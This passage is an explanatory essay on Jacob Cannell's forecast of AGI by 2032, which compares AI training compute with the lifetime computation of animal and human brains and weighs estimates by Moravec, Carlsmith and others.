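# Forecasting AGI from comparisons between deep learning and brains

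## The argument and what it needs to establish

In October 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about machine learning and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, forecast a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2032. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Cannell based the forecast on a comparison between AI systems and brains. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI, trains large networks of simple units that loosely imitate brain cells. Cannell argued that these networks already do about as well as the brain regions, and the whole animal brains, that use a similar amount of computation while they learn. Cannell estimated that a human brain uses more computation in growing up than had been used to train any AI system in the comparison by 2022, but that the gap was small and closing fast.

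### Brains, networks and a common unit

A brain computes with neurons, cells that send one another short electrical pulses. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and most of what an animal remembers seems to be stored in the strength of its synapses. A human brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. In mammals, most synapses are in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, where different areas specialise in sight, hearing, language and so on. An area with a fairly specific job like these is called a brain module.

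An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes on the sum. To train the network, a computer repeatedly shows it examples, measures its error and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce that error. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 170 billion parameters and learned by predicting the next word in a large body of text. People usually compare parameters to synapses because a parameter scales a signal much as a synapse does. The human brain has about 600 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

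Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. Researchers compare such numbers by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are too uncertain for smaller differences to be meaningful.

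Cannell compares brains and AI systems by their cumulative optimization power, P = C × T, where C is the computation a learner does in each cycle and T is the number of cycles it goes through while learning. P is the training compute for an AI system and the lifetime compute for a brain, meaning the operations the brain performs up to maturity. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for instance, has about 10^4 synapses and takes 10^5 seconds to mature, so at 100 cycles per second its P is about 10^11. Cannell's figure for a human is 10^25, about thirty times the training compute of GPT-3.

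### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. What a learning system can do depends mainly on the total computation that goes into its learning, provided that its design is reasonably flexible and efficient.
2. AI systems already match the brain modules and animal brains whose lifetime compute is close to their training compute.
3. The human brain is exceptional only in scale. It is a large primate brain that learns for a long time, with no special mechanism that other animals lack.
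4. The training compute of leading AI systems is about to reach the human figure.

If all this is true, Cannell concluded, AGI follows in roughly a decade unless something breaks the trend.

The matches between AI systems and brains are evidence for the claim about computation because, in each match, two very different learners with a similar P are about equally capable. Cannell claimed that P explains more of the variation in a ranking of brains and networks by intelligence than any other simple measure he knew of, though he predicted only a noisy correlation. The claim that the human brain is exceptional only in scale then extends the pattern from bees, cats and patches of cortex to a whole person. Without that claim, a network trained with 10^25 FLOP might have only the abilities of a scaled-up cat brain.

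Growth in training compute is the easiest part of the argument to check, and an error there has a limited effect on the forecast. If companies take five years longer than expected to reach the human figure, the predicted date is about five years too early. But if human reasoning depends on a mechanism that evolved only in our own ancestors, or if brains get far more out of each operation than networks do, reaching the human figure gives no reason to expect AGI. So the forecast depends most on the claims that capability follows computation and that people differ from other animals only in scale.

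Even these two claims are not quite enough. Cannell called P a constraint on capability, and he thought it the dominant one because evolution selects against brains that waste energy and markets drive out companies that waste money. But a constraint gives only an *earliest* date for AGI. A forecast of AGI *by* 2032 also needs a latest date, so it must assume that soon after the computation becomes affordable, somebody finds a design that uses it well.

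Cannell did make that assumption, and defended it. He accepted that AGI might need new algorithms, and that current deep learning was still behind the brain's own methods. But he thought ideas were easy to come by, and that researchers lacked good algorithms mainly because the hardware to test them at full scale was so expensive. He compared the problem to writing software when each full rebuild of the program takes months. With more hardware, he expected researchers to run more tests and find the algorithms they needed. On this view, a single project has almost no chance of producing AGI while its training compute is below the human range, and a rising chance once it is above. Cannell expected many models to pass the human figure without anyone considering them AGI.

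This is the weakest joint in the argument, and other forecasts that rely on the brain share it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, call the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI "assumed rather than demonstrated". (Brain-equivalent compute is the training compute that a forecaster judges equal to a given brain's lifetime compute.)

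Somebody must also want to build AGI. Cannell took seriously the possibility that large companies would stop just short of full generality, because a general agent might be dangerous or might seem so human that the public would come to regard its commercial use as slavery. He expected such worries to delay AGI by years rather than decades, since it would eventually become too cheap and easy to hold back. The 75% is his judgement after allowing for such obstacles, so it covers the invention and the decision to build as well as the hardware.

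### What would count as AGI

The term "AGI" began with a comparison to the brain. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Since then, people have used quite different tests for what counts as AGI.

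Some definitions of AGI are based on the work it can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a stricter definition requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasters who care about consequences often prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

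Other definitions concern cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and leaves out physical skills and economic value. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, two years later, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience, so a system could excel at mathematics and still fall well short on this test. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also use ten faculties, and propose to rank AI systems against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample in each, while one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. Either could be called AGI, though the second might arrive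 years after the first.

The choice of definition can change a forecast more than most disputes about brains do. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labor it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question without changing the definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI had arrived, which would be six years earlier than Cannell forecast. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

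Cannell did not set a formal test either. He wrote of AI about as capable as *Homo sapiens*, sketched an economy in which it replaces around half the workforce within a few years, and expected robots to lag behind. That is close to human-level cognitive work in general, which suits a method that uses one human brain as its reference point. But an average adult and a Nobel laureate have about the same lifetime compute, so a forecaster cannot tell from P which of them to expect AI to match.

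P also cannot establish when AGI would affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the times when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when society visibly changes. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond. Comparing training compute with lifetime compute bears only on when the capability first appears, probably inside the company that developed it.

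### Where the argument came from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, arrived at the idea through computer vision. At Stanford in the 1970s, his computer took hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision does far more than that every tenth of a second. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled the joke that the field was short two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow. People still disagree over whether AGI needs more hardware or better ideas.

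In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because a computer could already do its job, detecting edges and motion, with about 10^9 operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave him 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. He then extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach humanlike performance in about forty years.

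He later revised the requirement to 10^14 in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), where he scaled by volume instead, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The same book contains a forerunner of Cannell's animal comparisons. Moravec expected four generations of robots, a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He got this schedule by matching each animal's brain to rising computer power, as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) explains.

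Cannell reports Moravec's 1988 estimate as a prediction of AGI around 2028. That reading is natural, but Moravec summarized the estimate more narrowly in 2004, as a prediction that a $10,000 computer would perform ten trillion (10^13) operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. The difference matters because the hardware arrived without AGI. Several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s. By 2022, a single Nvidia A100, a chip then widely used to train AI, could perform about 6 × 10^14 at low precision.

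Part of the explanation is money. Moravec had first imagined a ten-year crash programme on the scale of the Apollo missions, and he lengthened the forecast when it became clear that nobody would pay for one. The other part is learning. Moravec had estimated how fast a machine must run to keep up with a brain, and Cannell improved on this by also counting the years a brain spends learning. Cannell estimated that even with the faster chip Nvidia was about to release in 2022, matching the computation in a human's years of learning would take one chip up to a thousand years, or a thousand chips up to a year.

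Speed and study time still do not explain why a machine that has both should end up as capable as a person. Cannell had offered an explanation in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He hypothesised that people learn nearly all their mental skills from experience, and that genes supply the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised the rival view, evolved modularity, in which the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Enough computation and the right data should produce the skills if Cannell is right, but under evolved modularity a network could equal the brain's computation and still lack the programs.

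Cannell's best evidence was an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex and could process vision, though less well than normal visual cortex. Blind people who learn to find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes also process these sounds largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

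One unconvinced reader of the essay pointed out that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, and that damage to one of them can cause a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. Cannell answered that damage to the hardware would destroy learned skills as surely as innate ones, which seems right. The reader also argued that people probably start with more built-in knowledge than deep networks, since they learn from far fewer examples. That objection is harder to dismiss. The ferret experiments show that cortex can adapt to serve a different sense, but not that it learns in the way artificial networks do or gets the same amount from each operation.

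Cannell concluded in 2015 that AGI could arrive around the time when people can train networks with about as many neurons and synapses as a brain. A single graphics chip could then handle some 10 million artificial neurons and 10 billion connections, four orders of magnitude short on both counts. His forecast of 2022 turned that loose expectation into a number and a date. Anyone who wants to make such a forecast, or to judge one, has to take these steps in order:

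1. Estimate the lifetime compute of the human brain and of the other brains in the comparison, with a realistic margin of error.
2. Compare AI systems with brain modules of similar compute, starting with vision and language, where researchers can check internal activity as well as performance.
3. Compare AI systems with whole animals, which also have to move about, choose what to learn and stay alive.
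4. Find out whether the human brain differs from other brains in anything besides scale.
5. Fix a definition of AGI, project when training compute will reach the human figure, and add time for finding the algorithms and deciding to build.
6. Check the date against what AI systems have done since.

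## Estimating a brain's lifetime computation

To apply his formula, P = C × T, to a brain, Cannell counted one operation per synapse per step. He assumed 100 steps per second, because synapses work at a maximum of about 100 signals a second, and counted the seconds until the animal matures. The calculations are short:

- **Honeybee:** 10^9 synapses × 100 per second × 10^6 seconds (about ten days) = 10^17 operations.
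- **Cat:** 1.2 × 10^12 synapses × 100 per second × 2 × 10^7 seconds (about eight months) = roughly 2 × 10^21.
- **Raven:** 2 × 10^12 synapses × 100 per second × 10^8 seconds (about three years) = 2 × 10^22.
- **Human:** 10^16 operations per second × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^25.

Cannell based his estimates for the cat and the raven on published neuron counts, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron. The raven has less than twice as many synapses as the cat, so most of the tenfold difference between their estimates comes from the raven's longer youth. He estimated brain modules as a share of the whole brain. The language areas are about 10% of the human brain, which gives 10^24. An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human brain and matures ten times faster, and the visual cortex is about a tenth of the monkey's brain, which gives 10^21 for that module.

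### Cannell's table

Cannell set these figures beside the training compute of well-known AI systems. He also estimated each learner's capacity (the number of connections times the bits that each can store) and the amount of data it learns from. These are the main rows, in order of P:

| System | P (operations) | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 10^11 | 10^5 | 10^8 | Roundworm brain |
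| MNIST network | 10^14 | 4 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^6 | Early network that reads handwritten digits |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^9 | Network that plays Atari games |
| Honeybee | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 | Whole brain |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 | Image classifier of 2012 |
| Lizard | 10^19 | 10^11 | 10^13 | Whole brain |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | unknown | 2 × 10^11 | Go player of professional strength |
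| CLIP | 10^21 | 10^12 | 10^13 | OpenAI's general vision model |
| Owl monkey visual cortex | 10^21 | 10^12 | 10^14 | Brain module |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 | Whole brain |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 | Whole brain |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 | OpenAI's Minecraft player |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 | Language model |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^12 | 10^13 | DeepMind's language model |
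| Human language areas | 10^24 | 10^14 | 6 × 10^10 to 10^15 | Brain module |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 | Whole brain |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | 0 | 0 | Computers securing a cryptocurrency |

A neural network's training computation includes correcting its parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as computing its output. Cannell's count for brains includes only the signals that pass through synapses, not the chemical changes by which synapses learn. This difference amounts to a factor of about three, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

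### Signals per second and operations per signal

Joseph Carlsmith made a far more detailed estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. His background is in philosophy, but he consulted more than 30 experts.

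Asking how much computation would be enough to match a brain is different from asking how many operations a brain performs. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would surely be enough, but the steel bridge has no single equivalent in bricks, and a cleverer design might need fewer.

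Carlsmith relied most on what he called the mechanistic method. He reasoned that a process inside a neuron matters to what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. So he counted signals and asked how much arithmetic each one needs:

1. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses arrive at synapses every second.
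3. Each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The low figure of 1 FLOP comes from treating an arriving pulse as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure accounts for how the pulse's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that this takes 40 FLOP or more, and Carlsmith added a margin. He thought the same range would probably also cover determining whether a neuron fires, as well as learning, which is mostly slower than signalling. He did not expect the brain's other chemical signals to add much, because they are slower still or less precisely aimed.

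The firing rate he uses is at least a hundred times lower than the 100 per second in Cannell's formula. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all its neurons to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 pulses per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often show higher rates, but researchers tend to record active cells and may miss large numbers of nearly silent ones.

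Cannell also put the average at about one pulse per second, or roughly 10^14 signals a second across the brain. He reached 10^16 by converting these signals into the kind of arithmetic that AI chips do. These chips usually do dense computation, multiplying every connection in every step even where the input is zero. The brain's computation is sparse, because a synapse does its work only when a pulse arrives. With 100 steps and one pulse per second, a synapse is idle in 99 of every 100 steps, so a dense network would need 100 times as many operations to do the same job.

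So the disagreement is mostly about whether to count the steps in which a synapse receives no pulse. Carlsmith did not count them, and regarded multiplication by zero as an engineering problem that better chips could solve. He noted that many brain simulations instead update every synapse at each time step, whether or not a pulse has arrived. With one step per millisecond, that requires 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several operations.

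Using peak rates without any such justification gives much higher numbers. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses the highest firing rate that a neuron's recovery time after each pulse would allow, 1,000 to 2,000 pulses per second, and gets 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. No brain could sustain that rate, so the estimate describes what the hardware could do in a brief burst and is a poor basis for a lifetime total.

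Over 10^9 seconds of learning, Carlsmith's range becomes 10^22 to 10^26 operations. His best guess, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, becomes 10^24. Cannell's 10^25 is ten times that, but well within Carlsmith's range. The width of the range is a bigger problem, because GPT-3's training compute in 2020 was about thirty times a human's lifetime compute at the low end and about a three-hundredth of it at the high end. Carlsmith did not multiply by a lifetime himself. He warned that training a system takes vastly more computation than running it, and that his figures do not imply that AI systems as capable as people will arrive soon.

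Carlsmith also tried scaling up from parts of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina. Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, number of neurons or another measure. Modern networks that predict the firing of retinal cells give 10^16 to 10^20. Starting from an efficient image classifier and guessing what share of the visual cortex does the same job gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, though Carlsmith called some of those guesses "very made-up". The results overlap with his main range, but he gave them less weight because nobody knows everything that these parts of the brain do.

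Later papers have mostly reused the older numbers, so they don't independently confirm them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is thought to be so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17 drawn from earlier reviews, and acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer".

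### Why the choice of units partly cancels out

Much of the uncertainty of four orders of magnitude applies to every brain in the table at once, so it may be less damaging than it looks to a forecast that depends on reaching a particular total. If we follow Carlsmith and count only the pulses that arrive, at one per second, every brain's P falls by a factor of 100. The human total becomes 10^23, which GPT-3 had passed by 2020.

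But the estimates for the language areas and the owl monkey's visual cortex also fall, to 10^22 and 10^19. By these estimates, GPT-3 used thirty times as much computation as the language areas, and CLIP used a hundred times as much as the monkey's visual cortex. If those networks are only about as good as the brain modules, AI gets far less out of each operation than a brain does, and a network would need well over 10^23 operations to match a person.

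The ratio between the whole brain and its language areas is about ten on either count. So a forecaster who is confident that a language model equals the language areas can skip the neuroscience and estimate the brain's lifetime computation by multiplying the model's training compute by ten. For GPT-3 and Chinchilla, this gives 3 to 6 × 10^24, close to Cannell's figure. The shortcut works only if the match is good and the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate, per synapse, than the language areas. With this shortcut, much of the uncertainty comes from the comparisons between AI systems and brains rather than from biology.

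### The learning period and evolution

The length of the learning period matters much less. Cannell counted the animals' time only up to maturity but counted humans' time up to about age 30. Stopping at 15 would halve the human total, and counting a whole 80-year life would nearly triple it.

A harder problem is that P leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the layout, instincts and learning rules of the brain an animal inherits. Cannell conceded that evolution contributed far more than learning does to the abilities of the smallest brains. A roundworm's P of 10^11 therefore explains rather little of what it can do.

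Cannell thought the omission was harmless for large brains. The human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the capacity he estimated for the brain, so people cannot inherit the settings of a trained brain in the way that a company can copy a trained network. Evolution is also slow. By the age of 30, a person's brain has been through about 10^11 steps, which Cannell thought comparable to the number of generations since our distant single-celled ancestors.

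This shows that most of an adult's *knowledge* must come from learning, but even a short learning rule can greatly improve learning. If evolution found one that gets a hundred times more from each experience than today's training methods do, it would fit easily in the genome, and P would not reflect it. Training compute also leaves out the failed experiments and decades of research behind a network's design. Leaving out both evolution and AI research is fair only if they produced learners of roughly equal quality. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, included evolution's computation as one of several possible yardsticks in her 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors.

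### How much a single neuron computes

Cannell and Carlsmith both assume that a neuron does something fairly simple with its inputs. Research on dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals, has put this in doubt. Signals that arrive close together on the same branch can strengthen one another or set off a local pulse, so a branch may do some computation before any signal reaches the cell body.

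David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated the relationship is between a neuron's inputs and its output. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels per layer. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the neuron's voltage. When they removed the receptors' effects, a small network with a single hidden layer was enough.

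*Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (Nautilus magazine, 2021) suggested thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks of five to eight layers each. Carlsmith worked out how much computation that would take. The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^30 operations over 30 years, which is 200,000 times Cannell's total.

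Carlsmith took the result seriously but did not adopt the number, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, and released their data so that others could look for one. They also required very precise predictions, though in many parts of the brain only the average firing rate may matter. In addition, the computation needed to predict something is a bad guide to what that thing can do. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as telling handwritten digits apart. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the high estimate.

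Other attempts to model neurons have used much less computation. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted the firing of a detailed model neuron with a simple two-layer network, which explained 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single layer. These figures suggest that dendrites add only a little computation. A weakness of these experiments and Beniaguev's is that they test one computer model against another, because nobody can yet record all the inputs that reach a neuron in a living brain.

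Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the tree structure of dendrites should limit the extra computation. Each branching point can combine the signals that reach it, but a tree cannot have more branching points than inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and deciding whether to fire takes about 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each do their own small calculation first, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Even with one calculation for every input, the total is about eleven times the original.

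The argument works less well for Carlsmith's estimate than for Cannell's. Carlsmith counted computation only for arriving pulses. If every branch had to be recalculated each millisecond whether or not a pulse arrived, a neuron with 100 or 1,000 branches could need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as he estimated. Cannell had already counted every synapse in every step, so the branches would multiply his estimate by about ten at most, provided they need updating no more than 100 times a second.

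The comparisons with AI also count against the very high figure. If the brain used 2 × 10^21 useful FLOP/s, the language areas would have a lifetime compute of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and GPT-3 would have nearly matched them with a millionth of that. That would mean either that artificial networks are vastly more efficient than brains or that most of what happens inside a neuron adds little that a simpler unit couldn't provide, and neither would make AGI harder to reach.

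Neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a brain simulation needs. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows single molecules. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues still call the question central and unresolved in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). They also report that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, which P does not measure, rather than processing power.

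### What the energy budget allows

Cannell argues that the brain could not power the computation that much higher estimates imply. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Carlsmith calculated that a perfect computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and only about 10^19 if it used multiplier circuits like today's, which erase hundreds of bits in each operation.

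Real switches need far more than the minimum energy because they must work reliably and send their results along wires. Cannell put the practical limit at about 10^-18 joules per switch. At that limit, ten watts can power 10^19 switches per second. If each multiplication takes several hundred switches, that allows roughly 10^16 multiplications per second, which is Cannell's estimate. By contrast, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts would leave 10^-20 joules for each operation, a hundredth of the energy needed for one reliable switch.

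This is a good argument against the idea that the brain literally performs 10^21 digital operations per second, but it is weaker as a limit on what a computer would need to replace a brain. A neuron's chemistry may do with little energy what a digital computer can do only through long calculation. Carlsmith also notes that, in theory, even very complicated computations are possible with very few erased bits. Most of the experts he asked about this still expected the true requirement to be far below the energy limit. He gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, though he did not regard the limit as a clean upper bound.

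In an earlier essay, Cannell made the bolder claim that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the best that physics allows for a conventional computer of its size. This set off a long dispute on LessWrong in 2023, which included *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Critics objected that he had calculated the brain's temperature as if it cooled by radiating heat into space, when blood carries the heat away. They also disputed his figures for the energy lost in wiring and asked why a nearly optimal machine would pump thousands of ions and molecules to send one signal. Cannell's claim did not cover exotic designs such as reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits.

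The dispute matters more for how far computers might one day surpass brains than for the figure of 10^25. If the critics are right, a better machine could do more computation with the same power, so the energy budget no longer implies that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. But a brain that wastes energy does less computation than its budget allows, so the criticism gives no reason to raise the estimate.

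### Does capability follow P?

Even with a reliable figure for every brain, Cannell would still need to show that capability depends mainly on P. His evidence was the table, but the intelligence ranking that P was meant to explain was hypothetical. He asked readers to imagine a committee of experts drawing it up, and he published no scores and calculated no correlation.

P ranks the six whole brains in the order one would expect without calculating it: roundworm, bee, lizard, cat, raven, human. But the number of synapses and the time to maturity each give the same order, so the ranking is no evidence that the product of the two is a better measure than either one alone. Elephants and whales, which have very large brains and long lives, would be a harder test, and Cannell discussed them separately as possible exceptions.

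Comparisons among the AI systems don't help much either. Most of the systems do different jobs, and Cannell accepted that ranking a Go program against a speech recogniser is close to meaningless. When two networks do the same job, as AlexNet and CLIP do, the one with more training compute is better. This is good evidence that more training helps networks, but it doesn't show how networks compare with brains.

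The claim therefore depends on a handful of comparisons between AI systems and brains. Cannell ranked CLIP slightly above the owl monkey's visual cortex, which has the same P. He put GPT-3 near the human language areas, which have about three times its P. He thought most people would place the Atari player DQN around the level of a bee or perhaps a lizard, though it had 25 times less compute than a bee and 2,500 times less than a lizard. He put the Minecraft player VPT around the level of a cat, though it had 25 times more compute than a cat. The comparisons with brain modules fit the claim well, but those with whole animals are off by one to three orders of magnitude, in both directions.

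The rankings are also uncertain. When a reader judged Gato, a DeepMind system trained on hundreds of different tasks, to be less capable than a typical lizard, Cannell replied that he would put it closer to a raven. Lizards and ravens are more than three orders of magnitude apart in his own table. If two well-informed people can disagree that much about one system, a real committee might not have produced a usable ranking of AI systems and animals.

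The choice of examples also limits the comparison, because nearly all of them are successes. Cannell said he chose them "semi-randomly", by their importance, before doing any calculations, and he added VPT after readers commented. A table of famous networks and surviving species can show what the best learners achieve with a given P, which is what Cannell set out to describe, but not how often a learner with that much compute falls short.

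The cryptocurrency Ethereum is the one clear failure in the comparison, and it was included to show that computation counts only if it goes into learning. Until September 2022, Ethereum secured its payments by having computers race to solve puzzles that had no other use. Cannell estimated that this used the equivalent of about three million graphics cards for five years, or 5 × 10^28 operations. That is 5,000 times a human's lifetime compute, and it produced no intelligence.

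Cannell therefore added the conditions that the network must be flexible and efficient, and that its capacity must be roughly proportional to the data it learns from. A network with too little capacity cannot store what it is shown, while one with too much wastes operations on unnecessary connections. Ethereum mining does not meet these conditions because it has no capacity and no data. The early network for reading digits had far more capacity than its data could fill, and Cannell pointed out that researchers can remove many of its connections without harm.

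Cannell called the match between capacity and data "shockingly good". The match is respectable, but it depends on how one measures the two. Many networks reuse one parameter for many connections, and Cannell counted their capacity as if every connection had its own. He also counted images and video after compression, because the eye compresses what it sees before passing it on. Measured this way, VPT's data and capacity are about equal. With its actual parameters and uncompressed video, VPT has 200,000 times as much data as capacity. The brains need no such adjustments, and their ratio of data to capacity is 1,000 in the roundworm, 10 in humans and 1 in the cat.

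There are good reasons for each condition, but together the conditions make the claim hard to refute. If a network trained with 10^25 FLOP were no cleverer than a raven, someone could say that its design was not flexible enough. The claim is testable only if forecasters say beforehand which designs meet the conditions.

When readers pointed out examples that didn't fit the model, Cannell answered that it predicts only a correlation. He thought even a weak correlation would be strong evidence for the model, because it is so simple and there are so many possible examples. This argument works against the view that computation and intelligence are unrelated, but much less well against the view that brain size or the amount of data matters more, since those would produce a similar correlation. Cannell also said he could easily add hundreds or thousands of examples, but the table has only 17, not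 counting Ethereum.

A forecast needs more than a correlation. P rises by fourteen orders of magnitude from the roundworm to the human, so the correlation would barely weaken if AI systems needed 100 times as much compute as brains to do the same things. But AGI would then need 10^27 operations instead of 10^25. Only close comparisons between particular networks and particular brains can reveal such a difference.

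## Comparing vision models with the visual cortex

Cannell placed CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021, between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and it can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of them. Its training went through 400 million pictures 32 times, at about 10^11 operations per picture, which gives a P of about 10^21.

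That equals the figure for the owl monkey's visual cortex, which Cannell scaled down from the human brain's 10^25. He gave no figure for the human visual cortex, but if it is about a tenth of the brain, as he assumed for the monkey, its lifetime compute is 10^24.

"Between monkey and human" therefore covers three orders of magnitude. Networks and brains are about equally efficient per operation if CLIP's vision is only as good as an owl monkey's, but networks are a thousand times more efficient if it is as good as a person's.

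Cannell knew that good scores can mislead. Neural networks first outscored people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, around 2015, but later tests showed that they relied on brittle cues and made simple mistakes. ResNet-152, a network from that time, took only about 10^19 FLOP to train, according to a figure Carlsmith cites. Networks therefore matched people on ImageNet with a hundredth of CLIP's computation. Cannell ranked CLIP higher because it was more robust and could handle more kinds of classification tasks. He expected AI to reach human-level vision around 2024, give or take three years.

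Researchers have since tested claims like Cannell's in two ways. In behavioural tests, they give a model and a person the same task, and in neural tests, they use a model's internal activity to predict recordings from a brain. The monkeys in these experiments are usually macaques, which have larger brains than owl monkeys, so the results are more directly relevant to the upper end of Cannell's range than to the lower end.

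### Giving models and people the same task

The best networks now recognise objects in clear photographs as accurately as people do. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of published networks with five people who had labelled most of ImageNet's test pictures in a year-long experiment. Of the networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range and four scored above it.

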